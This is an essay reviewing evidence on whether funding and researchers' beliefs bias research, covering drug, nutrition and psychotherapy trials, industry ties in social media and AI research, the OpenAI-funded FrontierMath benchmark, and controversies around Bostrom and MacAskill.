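In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for an email he had sent to a mailing list in the 1990s, in which he wrote that Black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. He disowned the message, but many readers thought the apology inadequate, partly because he declined to say whether genes contribute to differences between groups. The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned his words. Oxford University investigated, and Bostrom later reported that it accepted his apology as sincere and did not consider him a racist.

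The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005, closed in April 2024. According to its closing statement, the institute had been in a dispute with the university's philosophy faculty, which froze its hiring and fundraising in 2020, more than two years before the apology, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The email may have made the institute harder to defend by then, but no public evidence shows that it did.

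Bostrom's colleagues lost their jobs at the institute when it closed, but some continued their careers. Ord stayed at Oxford and joined its AI Governance Initiative. Owain Evans, another former researcher at the institute, now leads an AI safety group in Berkeley. Both are prominent, though, and anyone who quietly left the field would be harder to find.

MacAskill had a long connection with Sam Bankman-Fried. When Bankman-Fried was a student, MacAskill encouraged him to earn money in order to give it away, and in 2022 he offered to put him in touch with Elon Musk about buying Twitter. *Time* reported in March 2023 that people had warned MacAskill and other leaders of the movement about Bankman-Fried's conduct years before FTX collapsed. A law firm hired by Effective Ventures, a charity of which MacAskill had been a trustee, found no evidence that anyone there had known about the fraud. MacAskill's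 history with Bankman-Fried is a reason to question his judgement of donors, but it has little bearing on an argument about AI that he makes with a coauthor.

There seems to be no documented case of a researcher losing a job, a grant or a publication because of a paper written with Bostrom or MacAskill. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because people who turn down an applicant rarely give such a reason. The public attacks of 2026 named many of the two men's associates, but mostly over money, jobs and friendships.

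Retraction studies are a poor guide to how much credibility Bostrom's coauthors might lose. A retraction gives readers a reason to doubt a team's data or methods, and everyone on the paper had some chance to catch the problem. Bostrom's email gives readers no reason to doubt the work he coauthored. For example, it has no bearing on whether the equations are right in the mathematical model of a race to build AI that he published with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman in 2016.

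The losses that Hussinger and Pellens measured are therefore better treated as an upper limit, as they themselves describe them, than as a forecast. The study of sexual misconduct is a closer comparison in one way, because it concerns sound research, but those scientists had been accused of serious wrongdoing at work. A reasonable guess is that a typical coauthor of a controversial philosopher would lose at most a few percent of their citations, and perhaps none in computer science. A junior researcher with few other papers could lose more.

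A coauthor's views do matter when they bear on the paper's subject. Shulman and Bostrom also wrote a 2014 article about selecting embryos for cognitive ability. A reader who knows about the email can fairly check how that article handles the evidence on genes and intelligence, but would still need to find a mistake in it before rejecting its conclusions.

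## Does funding bias results in the fields where this has been measured?

Studies of trust and citations measure how people react to a researcher's ties, not whether the research is worse. Measuring that requires comparing the findings of researchers who have a tie with the findings of those who don't. Medicine has the most such comparisons, because companies pay for so many trials and most published trials name their funder. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* recounts that hundreds of studies since the mid-1990s have looked for a funding effect, a statistical association between who paid for a study and whether its result suits the payer.

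### Drugs and medical devices

The standard reference is Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017), which reviewed 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies with others. Cochrane is an international organisation that reviews medical evidence. Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked (margin of error 1.17 to 1.37). At that rate, if 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 out of 100 company-sponsored studies would. Company-sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (margin of error 1.19 to 1.51). Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. Only four papers compared findings on harms, too few to show a difference either way. No later update seems to have replaced these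 figures, and *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for writing trial protocols, still cites the 1.34.

Lundh and colleagues found that company-funded studies did not differ from other studies in how well they assigned patients to treatments at random, kept track of them or reported the planned outcomes, and were more often properly blinded. A reader who went through the usual checklist would therefore have missed whatever caused the gap. However, the conclusions of company-funded studies agreed with the studies' own results less often.

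### Food and drink

*Relationship between Funding Source and Conclusion among Nutrition-Related Scientific Articles* (Lesser, Ebbeling and colleagues, 2007) examined 206 articles on the health effects of soft drinks, juice and milk. Two of the researchers classified the articles' conclusions without knowing who had funded them, and a third classified the funders without seeing the conclusions. Only 111 articles named a funder. Of these, 24 were funded entirely by industry and 52 had no industry funding.

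The contrast was sharpest among interventional studies, which expose people or human tissue to the drink. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) reports that none of the 16 funded by industry alone reached an unfavourable conclusion, compared with seven of the other 19. Across all types of article, the odds of a favourable rather than an unfavourable conclusion were 7.6 times as high with industry funding. But the margin of error runs from 1.3 to 46, so the true effect could be slight or very large.

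Later nutrition studies give very different estimates of the size of the effect. In *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship*, three of four reviews sponsored by the artificial sweetener industry had favourable results, compared with one of 23 reviews without industry sponsors, but four reviews is a tiny sample. A broader analysis by Rao, described in *A Meta-Epidemiological Study of Positive Results in Clinical Nutrition Research*, found only 3.2 percent more positive findings in industry-funded studies, mostly because of research on grains.

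How much a funder can distort a literature also depends on how much of it the funder pays for. *The characteristics and extent of food industry involvement in peer-reviewed research articles* (Sacks, Riesenberg and colleagues, 2020) found that about 13 percent of the articles it examined, published in leading nutrition journals in 2018, disclosed food-industry involvement. In medicine, by one estimate, industry funds 70 percent of clinical trials.

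### Is the money the cause?

An association between funding and results doesn't prove that the money changed anything. Companies may fund drugs that they already have good reason to think will work, so their trials should succeed more often. They may also choose easier tests. *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* found positive results in 85 percent of industry-funded trials and 67 percent of others. When it compared only trials with the same type of control group, the gap shrank to 14 points for trials against an active treatment and 9 points for trials against a placebo or no treatment, and neither gap was statistically significant. In hand surgery, *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials* examined 178 trials and found no link between authors' conflicts and results that suited the funder.

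The best evidence on whether funding itself affects results comes from Oostrom (2024). *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* compares trials of the same pairs of psychiatric drugs under different funders. For example, Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, paid for 14 trials of it against Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of those trials, but in only one of the three with other funding.

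Across all the drug pairs, a drug's measured advantage over the others in its trial was 0.17 standard deviations larger when its maker was involved, about half of the average advantage of 0.35. Oostrom also confirmed both innocent explanations, that companies test more effective drugs and that they pick weaker competitors, but the 0.17 is what remains after holding the drugs fixed. Sponsored trials also tended to come earlier in a drug's life, and allowing for that lowered the estimate to 0.14.

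Most of the effect seems to arise after a trial ends. Sponsored trials were much more likely to be published when the sponsor's drug had done well, while the result made little difference to whether other trials were published. Adding the unpublished trials that Oostrom could find reduced the effect by 20 percent. Many more are missing, and the effect fell by about 50 or 90 percent depending on how she accounted for them. Differences in trial design that she could observe, such as dosage and patients' age, accounted for about 4 percent. These shares are rough because they rest on guesses about trials that nobody outside the companies has seen.

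The effect was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require public registration of trials before patients enrolled. Other practices changed in the same years, so registration may not explain the whole drop. The drop is still what one would expect if unpublished trials are the main problem. If they are, the American doctors in Kesselheim's experiment had good reason to mark down even rigorous trials that a company had funded.

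### How honest researchers can produce a biased literature

Funding can affect research at every stage, from the choice of question to the decision to publish, without anyone inventing data.

A funder can pay for accurate research on causes of harm other than its own product. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) points out that tobacco companies promoted research on asbestos, which does cause lung cancer. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a set of food-industry projects, of which 40 percent looked at lack of exercise as a cause of ill health and 10 percent looked at highly processed food.

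Researchers who want a drug to look good can design a trial that compares it with a placebo instead of its best rival. A 2006 overview found that most industry-funded trials used a placebo, another of the company's own drugs or a different dose of the same drug. Design can also make a rival look bad. In 1996, an analysis with no company funding concluded that the herb St John's wort helped with mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, then backed a trial that found the herb ineffective for major depression. Critics objected that even the herb's strongest supporters did not expect it to work on patients that ill. Both findings could be correct because the studies looked at different levels of depression, so a headline about either would mislead if it left out the level.

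Sponsors can choose not to publish a disappointing trial, or the researchers can lose interest in writing it up. Some sponsors have a contractual right to decide whether results are published. In *Conclusions of clinical trials assessing monoclonal antibodies and sponsored by pharmaceutical industry*, 81 percent of trials had positive results when the funder controlled the data and publication, compared with 63 percent when it did not. With only 82 trials, chance could account for the gap. Even if every result were published, someone could still choose which ones to publicise. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) models a propagandist who watches all the scientists and passes selected results to policy makers.

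Authors choose which results to emphasize. The EXCEL trial, sponsored by a stent manufacturer, compared stents with bypass surgery for people with a diseased coronary artery. After five years, the two groups did not differ on the main outcome, which combined deaths, strokes and heart attacks, but more of the stent patients had died. Van Beersel Krejčíková, Korfitsen and colleagues (2026), in *Non-financial conflicts of interest in medicine*, report that the manuscript played down the deaths and that the chair of the trial's surgical committee resigned over it. The cardiologists who helped run the trial also fit stents for a living, so the manufacturer's money may not have been the only influence.

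**Self-censorship.** Researchers who expect a funder to dislike a finding may not look for it, or may understate it. This is the hardest mechanism to measure because it leaves no unpublished trial to discover. In the 1980s, drug companies cancelled their contracts with the cardiologist Robert Winkle after he identified a deadly side effect of the drugs he was testing, which gave his colleagues a motive to avoid reporting similar findings.

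A funder may be able to get favorable results without influencing anyone, by choosing researchers who already use methods that suit it. Pacific Standard's *The Other Money Problem in Drug Trials* reports that more than half of the lead investigators in one sample of drug trials had personal financial ties to the industry. Trials led by investigators with such ties were more often positive, even after adjusting for who funded them. The ties might have swayed the investigators, or companies might have hired people whose trials tended to come out well.

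### Industrial selection

Holman and Bruner argue in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017) that this last mechanism is enough to bias a whole field. Their example is the drugs Winkle was testing, which suppress irregular heartbeats. Most heart attacks begin with an irregular heartbeat, so the drugs seemed likely to prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who proposed this idea in 1979, warned that the drugs could make matters worse. His group judged them by whether patients died, which took years and was expensive to measure. Winkle and another cardiologist, Joel Morganroth, measured whether the heartbeat became more regular, which took days or weeks.

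Drug companies funded researchers who used the quick method. Those researchers published prolifically, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels, and other cardiologists adopted the method without company funding. Morganroth chaired a conference held by manufacturers on how regulators should assess the drugs. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By then the drugs may have killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands.

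Morganroth held the same views before he took the companies' money. He and others could truthfully say that funding had not changed their minds. Several industry-funded researchers also helped lead the trial that exposed the danger. A search for signs of corruption in these researchers' papers would probably have found none.

To check that selection alone could do this, Holman and Bruner simulated a community of 20 scientists choosing between two treatments. One works 50 percent of the time and the other, the company's drug, 45 percent. The model works like this:

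1. Each scientist has a slightly different method, which makes each treatment look somewhat better or worse than it is.
2. In every round, scientists test the treatment they think is better, share the results and update their beliefs by Bayes' theorem.
3. The company pays for extra trials by any scientist whose method makes its drug look good enough.
4. Now and then a scientist leaves. The replacement copies somebody's method, most often that of a productive scientist.

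By design, the money never affects what any scientist believes or chooses to test. Yet the more the company spent, the less often the community settled on the better treatment. This happened only when scientists measured success in different ways to begin with, because otherwise the company had no basis for selecting some scientists over others.

Suppose ten groups study whether a technology is hazardous, and each publishes ten studies. Five groups use a sensitive method that finds a hazard in 60 percent of studies, and the other five use a stricter method that finds a hazard in 20 percent. A donor then pays each group using the sensitive method for 20 more studies, which triples their output.

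| | Sensitive method: hazards found | Strict method: hazards found | Whole literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the donor | 30 of 50 studies | 10 of 50 studies | 40% |
| After the donor | 90 of 150 | 10 of 50 | 50% |
| A second funder also pays for 20 studies by each of the most productive groups | 150 of 250 | 10 of 50 | 53% |
| The second funder ignores donor-funded studies when it judges productivity | 150 of 250 | 30 of 150 | 45% |

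The figure in the literature rises from 40 to 50 percent, although no group has changed its method or results. Newcomers can make the shift larger. If they copy methods in proportion to output, three quarters of the next generation will use the sensitive method, and if the donor again triples the output of the groups using it, the figure will reach 56 percent.

The last two rows correspond to Holman and Bruner's warning about independent funding. A public agency that rewards productivity may reward the people whom industry has already made productive. In their simulations, such an agency made the research community less reliable, while one that ignored company-funded work when assessing applicants made it more reliable. Many of the industry-funded cardiologists also had NIH grants.

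Selection of this kind does not always make a literature worse. The simulation assumed that the company's drug was inferior, but in the example nobody knows whether the sensitive method raises false alarms or the strict one misses real hazards. If the strict method is at fault, the donor has moved the literature closer to the truth. A reader can avoid the distortion by grouping studies by method before counting them. In every row of the table, the result is 60 percent with the sensitive method and 20 percent with the strict one, so the reader can ask which method is better instead of how many papers each side has.

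The model shows that a field can become biased in this way, but not how often this happens. The heart drugs are one well-documented case, which Holman and Bruner chose because it fits the model.

### Does belief bias research as money does?

Psychotherapy has the best evidence, because researchers often test treatments that they invented or practise themselves. An allegiance effect is an association between what researchers already believed and what their studies find. *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research* (Munder, Brütsch and colleagues, 2013) combined 30 meta-analyses and found an average correlation of 0.26 between a researcher's preference for a therapy and how well it did, a moderate association equivalent to about 7 percent of the variation in results. The size of the effect also depended on whether the meta-analysts themselves believed in allegiance bias.

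Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues (2015), in *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy*, compared trials within the same meta-analyses, 240 trials in all. They counted a trial as allegiant if, for instance, one of its authors had developed the therapy or trained the therapists. The odds ratio in favour of the therapy was 1.31 times as large in allegiant trials, with a margin of error from 1.03 to 1.66. It was 2.39 times as large when an author had both developed the therapy and trained or supervised the therapists. (The 1.31 looks very like Cochrane's figures for drug companies, but it measures the size of an effect instead of how often a study is favourable, so the two are not comparable.)

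The pattern was far from uniform. In 12 of the 30 meta-analyses, the allegiant trials had the smaller effects. There was no clear allegiance effect for cognitive behavioural therapy, or where someone had checked that therapists were delivering the treatment properly, although the numbers were too small to be sure that checking made the difference. As with the drug trials, allegiant studies scored no worse on overall quality.

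Researchers might favour a therapy (an "allegiance") because it works, just as a company might fund a drug because it works. *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?* (Munder, Flückiger and colleagues, 2012) tested this with 29 comparisons between versions of trauma-focused therapy that are about equally effective. If allegiance only reflected real differences in efficacy, it should not have predicted outcomes in these comparisons, but it explained 12 percent of the variation in them.

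Allegiance may still affect results partly through the treatment itself. Researchers who favour one therapy may train its therapists better and have the rival therapy delivered by people who don't believe in it, so that patients given the favoured therapy really do recover faster. The trial's results would then be accurate but a poor guide to which therapy is better. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?* found that many trials of humanistic therapy came from researchers who favoured something else, and that patients in the humanistic group often received a version no practitioner would recognise as the real treatment. One remedy is to have supporters of each therapy plan and supervise their own side of the trial.

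Belief probably biases results especially strongly in psychotherapy research, because therapists always know which treatment they are giving. Belief can also lead to fraud. The Australian obstetrician William McBride, who discovered that thalidomide harmed unborn children, became so sure that another drug did the same that he falsified data to prove it.

### Are beliefs conflicts of interest?

In 2005 a Scottish judge hearing a smoker's case against Imperial Tobacco decided that the company's well-paid expert witnesses were less biased than the other side's unpaid experts, who had spent their careers on the subject. Bero and Grundy (2016) use the case as a warning in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*. They argue that if every conviction counts as a conflict of interest, conflicts look universal and unavoidable, and attention shifts away from financial interests.

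They propose three rules of thumb for telling a conflict of interest from an ordinary interest. A researcher must be able, in principle, to get rid of the conflict, as they could with shares but not with their education. It must push in a consistent direction. Its influence can spread well beyond one person, as a sponsor's does. Close relationships can also count, since people predictably help their friends, though the effects rarely go beyond the immediate situation.

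An analysis of US drug advisory committees found that whenever an expert had to step aside over an "intellectual" conflict, the committee's decision favoured industry. It found no cases of experts having to step aside for supporting a product.

Lesser and colleagues argue that individual scientists' biases cancel out over time, since some build careers on a theory and others on refuting it, but that a company's money always biases research in the same direction. They cite a study of clinical trials in which authors' financial interests were associated with their conclusions, but their other interests were not.

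*Dangers of neglecting non-financial conflicts of interest in health and medicine* (Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth, 2018) argues that there are no meaningful conceptual differences and few practical ones between financial and non-financial conflicts, so both need careful attention. In a published debate, Wiersma and colleagues argued that researchers should disclose ideological biases. Their opponent, the health law professor Marc Rodwin, replied that many such interests are part of life and that nobody can eliminate them.

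The evidence on non-financial interests is inconclusive so far. Van Beersel Krejčíková and colleagues, who include Lundh of the Cochrane review, describe studies in which peer reviewers were kinder to people they knew and harder on findings that contradicted their own views. But there are few such studies, their quality varies, and few have been replicated. Van Beersel Krejčíková and colleagues still conclude that non-financial interests can sometimes be as powerful as financial ones.

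Much of the dispute is about what disclosure forms and exclusion rules should cover. Bero and Grundy could accept every finding about psychotherapy and still say that excluding believers would do more harm than good. Their opponents' best reply is that beliefs cancel out only if people in a field believe different things. The trials of humanistic therapy suggest that a field can lack this variety even without a sponsor. That is more likely if a funder chooses people for their beliefs, and the effects of money and belief are then hard to separate. A foundation's grant would arguably meet all three of Bero and Grundy's conditions even if nobody involved stood to make a profit, because a researcher can decline the grant, the foundation's preferences can push in one direction for years, and its money can reach a whole field.

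Disclosure is a weak safeguard here, because researchers seldom declare their beliefs. In a sample of 200 clinical trials, 57 percent disclosed financial interests and 4 percent disclosed nonfinancial ones. Cochrane lets someone who worked on a study help write a review that covers it, but requires other people to decide whether to include the study, extract its data and judge how far to trust it.

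## What has been found about industry money in AI and technology research?

Medical researchers can compare company-funded trials of a drug with independent trials of the same drug. This comparison is harder in technology research because companies often control the data an independent study would need. People who worry about industry money in this field have mostly counted ties to companies. They have found many, and also signs that papers with ties get more attention and that companies favour some topics over others. None of the studies described here tests whether papers with ties reach different results from independent papers on the same question.

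### The comparison with tobacco

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares the big technology companies with cigarette makers. In 1954, as evidence grew that smoking caused lung cancer, the cigarette companies took out advertisements in over 400 newspapers promising to cooperate with public health researchers. They also set up a council that later gave scientists hundreds of millions of dollars. Much of the research was sound, but most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of smoking. The people choosing the projects, often lawyers, rejected proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous and paid for studies of other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds.

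Abdalla and Abdalla argued that technology companies responded to their loss of public trust in the late 2010s much as tobacco companies had responded to theirs, by funding research, in this case on AI ethics. They looked up computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley and found 49 who had published on AI ethics. Of these, 19 had received a grant or award from a big technology company, 14 apparently had not, and 16 were unclear. Their main figure, 58 percent, is the share among the 33 professors whose funding they could determine. The true share among all 49 could be anywhere from 39 to 71 percent.

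Lawsuits forced cigarette companies to release internal documents that showed what they intended. Abdalla and Abdalla had no such documents for technology companies and did not claim that those companies set out to distort research. They wrote that they chose tobacco as a comparison partly to make use of readers' gut reaction against it. That comes close to guilt by association, since funding research the way tobacco companies did does not by itself show that a company distorts it. Google has used a similar argument in its own defence. It questioned critical research by the Campaign for Accountability because Oracle, which stood to gain from harming Google, had funded the group.

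### Ties in social media research

The most detailed count of industry ties covers social media research, not AI research. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four of their sister journals. They looked for authors who had taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, had worked for one of them, or had collaborated with its employees. They searched a public database of research papers and the companies' grant announcements, then checked every funding and employment tie by hand.

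Journals set a disclosure window, which is how far back authors must declare their interests. It is three years at *Nature*, four at *PNAS* and five at *Science*. A Google grant that ended four and a half years ago would be a disclosable tie in *Science* but not in the other two. Bak-Coleman and colleagues counted a paper as tied if at least one author had a tie within the journal's window.

| | Share of the 295 papers |
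|---|---|
| An author worked for a technology company | 8% |
| The authors declared a competing interest | 13% |
| A tie was visible somewhere in the paper | 20% |
| Public records showed a disclosable tie | 49% |

With its margin of error, the last figure ranges from 43 to 55 percent. Of the 227 papers whose authors explicitly declared no competing interests, 42 percent had a disclosable tie.

Only 21 percent of the 1,210 authors had ties to these companies, so the result does not mean that half of social media researchers do. A paper counts as tied if even one author has ties. If a fifth of all researchers had ties, a paper with four randomly chosen authors would have a 59 percent chance of counting as tied. Large teams will therefore look less independent than small ones, even if their members are no more likely to have ties.

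The most common tie was collaboration. Someone who once wrote a paper with a Microsoft researcher and took no money counts the same as someone with a large Meta grant. A tie to Google counts even if the paper is only about Facebook. Bak-Coleman and colleagues defend this by arguing that a company has an interest in findings about its competitors and about social media in general. This is a reasonable rule for disclosure, but it gives little indication of how strongly any one tie would influence a paper.

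The method also misses ties that public records rarely show, such as consulting work, shares and unrestricted gifts. When the researchers checked journal editors' CVs, they found that public records had revealed only 14 percent of the years in which a company had funded an editor. So the 49 percent figure probably undercounts disclosable ties, though it probably overcounts ties that would worry most readers.

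A tenth of the authors accounted for 79 percent of all the years of company funding and collaboration, and authors with six or more papers in these journals almost always had a company tie. This fits the industrial selection that Holman and Bruner described in heart research, in which companies back scientists whose methods already suit them. But companies may also seek out scientists who are already prominent, and the study doesn't show whether the prominence or the company tie came first.

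### Editors, reviewers and readers

Of 80 academic editors, 34 percent also had industry ties, and none of the published papers disclosed them. Of the papers handled by editors with ties, 11 percent were by the editor's own recent coauthors. The study found no independent editors who handled recent coauthors' papers. The 11 percent figure may be the most troubling in the study, because editors are supposed to step aside in such cases whether or not a company is involved, but it comes from a small sample.

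About 30 percent of the 82 reviewers who had agreed to be named had industry ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues used this figure to estimate that only one paper in five was free of ties among its authors, editors and reviewers. The estimate assumes that anonymous reviewers are as likely to have ties as named ones. It also depends heavily on counting a paper as tied if at least one of these people has a tie. If each of two reviewers has a 30 percent chance of a tie, about half of all papers will have a tied reviewer, whoever wrote them.

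Papers with industry ties received about twice as much attention as the others. Scientists cited them more, and they appeared more often in news stories, policy documents and social media posts. This might be because of the companies' publicity departments, the authors' fame, or the authors' access to exclusive data.

The researchers sorted the papers into five groups by the sources they cited, to see whether industry ties were concentrated in certain topics. Ties were about as common as expected in research on mental health, political behaviour and social networks. They were more common than expected in research on why people share misinformation, and rarer in research on the dynamics of the platforms themselves. Companies presumably prefer research on their users' mistakes to research on their products' faults. But they may also have funded misinformation research because the public was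 demanding action on the problem, and people who study platform design may be less willing to take company money.

The two groups of papers also complicate the finding about attention. Papers on misinformation sharing got half as many citations each as papers on platform dynamics, even though more of them had industry ties. There were nearly twice as many misinformation papers, so the two groups' total citations were similar. If company money increased the influence of misinformation research, it probably did so by increasing the number of papers.

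Bak-Coleman and colleagues declared their own ties, which include hotel stays at conferences that Google and Meta paid for and Microsoft's support for a research centre where two of them work. They have not released their data because it would identify individual scientists. That is understandable, but it means readers cannot check the counts.

### Ties in AI research

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) covers 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. It uses a narrower definition of a tie, counting a paper as industry-funded only if its authors thanked a company for funding. The share of such papers rose from 4 percent in 2016 to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022.

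Industry-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or charitable funding and 10 for papers that named no funder. Some of the gap could come from researchers citing software and datasets that companies release, such as PyTorch, a machine-learning library created by Meta. Funding is a poor guide to how often people will cite a particular paper. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations and say that funding accounts for 13.3 percent of the variation, but the correct figure is the square of the correlation, about 2 percent.

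The "greater insularity" in the title is slight. Industry-funded papers cited other industry-funded papers about 2 percentage points more than average. Papers with public or charitable funding showed a stronger tendency to cite papers from their own group, as did papers with no funder. Industry-funded papers also cited newer work than unfunded papers did, but only by about three months on average.

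In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) looked at the employers, rather than the funders, of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced today's chatbots. Of 58,687 papers, 28 percent had at least one author from a company, and in 2024 the share was more than a third. They counted every company affiliation as a conflict of interest, so their study measures how common these affiliations are and doesn't examine whether they affected anyone's judgement.

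Estimates of industry involvement depend heavily on how it is defined. In Bosten and Kleinberg's data, about a third of the papers at two of the field's main conferences had a company author. Gnewuch and Ruas found that only 11 percent of papers at the same conferences acknowledged company money between 2018 and 2022. Company employees may not think to acknowledge their employer as a funder, so Gnewuch and Ruas's "unfunded" group could include some papers written inside Google or Meta, which would blur the comparison between industry and everyone else.

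Bosten and Kleinberg also point out that the association behind the main language-processing conferences did not require authors to declare conflicts of interest. They suggest adding a statement or checkbox to the submission form. Readers can already see that an author works for Google, but a declaration might also reveal past jobs, grants and consulting.

### What companies choose to study

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to AI safety. It identified 1,178 papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI by researchers at five leading AI companies and six American universities. The companies devoted 16 percent of their papers to safety and reliability, compared with 12 percent for the universities. But company research concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, while research on ethics and bias came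 mostly from universities.

Strauss and colleagues then searched the titles and abstracts of all the generative AI papers for harms and high-risk uses that matter after release, such as misinformation, medicine and finance. Only 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of the universities' papers mentioned any of these.

The evidence only partly supports the idea that companies avoid awkward subjects. Misinformation came up in about 1.5 percent of university papers and 0.5 percent of company papers. But company papers were twice as likely as university papers to deal with false statements and coding errors, and about as likely to deal with flattery or persuasion. No paper covered the risk of people becoming addicted to AI systems or forming relationships with them. Companies may study errors more than misinformation because customers notice a model's mistakes, whereas misinformation mostly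 harms other people. The numbers are small, with only eight company papers on misinformation, and a keyword search will miss papers that use other words.

Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and a philosophy of existential risk, which they say treats the model itself as the source of danger and neglects how people use it. Either could lead a company to study alignment before release. The study recorded where authors worked, but not who funded them or what they believed, so it can't separate the two explanations.

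### Is there evidence of skewed results?

Bak-Coleman and colleagues and Strauss and colleagues found evidence that research topics are skewed. Both teams also found that work with company ties gets more attention, as did Gnewuch and Ruas. The other two studies only count ties. None of the five studies shows skewed results, but none was designed to look for them.

An earlier essay by Bak-Coleman and colleagues offers some examples of how company ties might affect results. In one, a Meta study of Facebook's benefits used a 10 percent threshold for statistical significance, which is more lenient than the usual 5. Academics who worked with Meta to study its platforms' effects on the 2020 US election used a stricter approach. They found that leaving Facebook reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6 percent. This result was significant before correcting for the number of outcomes tested (p = 0.015)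 but not after (0.076). The corrected result would have been significant under the threshold Meta used in its study of benefits.

The correction is good practice when a study tests many outcomes, although that contrast looks bad for Meta. Two examples picked by critics can't show that Meta usually chooses thresholds to suit itself. To find out, someone would have to collect all the company's studies and compare the thresholds used for benefits and harms.

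A more serious example from the election research is that Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content while the studies were running, and the published research did not mention them. Because of these measures, the academics were studying a platform with less harmful content than usual. The effect on the research would be the same even if Meta only wanted to protect the election. *Reply to González-Bailón et al.* adds that findings are harder to replicate when academics rely on a platform's own categories and classifiers. Both problems come from the company's control over what researchers could see, and disclosing a grant would not have fixed either.

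Companies can also influence how their own scientists describe results. Abdalla and Abdalla cite leaked documents in which Google told its researchers to "strike a positive tone" on certain topics. Readers of such papers might do better to check the data than to trust the summary, as with the company-funded drug trials whose conclusions did not match their results.

### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

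FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI created to test AI models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, over 60 mathematicians helped write the problems. Epoch introduced the benchmark in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had paid for it. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25 percent, a record. The same day, Epoch added a sentence to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support.

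In January 2025 a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that many contributors had not known about the company's role. Epoch then explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. The company could see the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was setting aside for independent tests.

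Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied to the LessWrong post that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing who was paying or that OpenAI had access to the data. According to Epoch's statement, however, it could tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, and Besiroglu acknowledged that it had told only some of them. He called this a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder.

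OpenAI's access to the FrontierMath problems was a greater threat to the scores than its funding. Besiroglu said the company had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Several people replied that OpenAI could still use them to compare versions of a model during development and keep whichever did best. Its competitors could not do this, so the benchmark might have favoured OpenAI's models even if OpenAI kept to the agreement.

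There is no clear evidence that this happened. Epoch's lead mathematician said he believed the 25 percent score but could not vouch for it until Epoch had run its own test. Epoch published that test in April 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). Gülen (2025) reported a score of about 10 percent in *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*.

But Epoch and OpenAI had not run the same test. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* reports that Epoch used a newer set of 290 problems and that OpenAI may have used an older set of 180. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release, said the public version was a different model from the one it had tested and used less computing power. A better check would compare one model's scores on the 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI had never seen with the same model's scores on equally hard problems whose solutions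 OpenAI had seen.

Ordinary mistakes in the problems may have distorted FrontierMath scores more than OpenAI's involvement did. According to systems-analysis.ru, Epoch released a new version of the benchmark in June 2026 after finding errors in 42 percent of the 350 original problems. OpenAI may have helped find some of the errors, since Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a FrontierMath data audit among its work with the company in 2026.

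Epoch now promises to disclose any industry sponsorship and data access. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) includes a notice that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. The critics who prompted these changes explained how the tie could affect the scores, so they were not relying on guilt by association.

### Unlisted jobs in an AI policy article

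In 2024, seventeen researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before they commit to far-reaching rules. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reported in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that five of the seventeen had company roles that the 2024 article did not mention. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had co-founded companies including Databricks, Together AI and World Labs.

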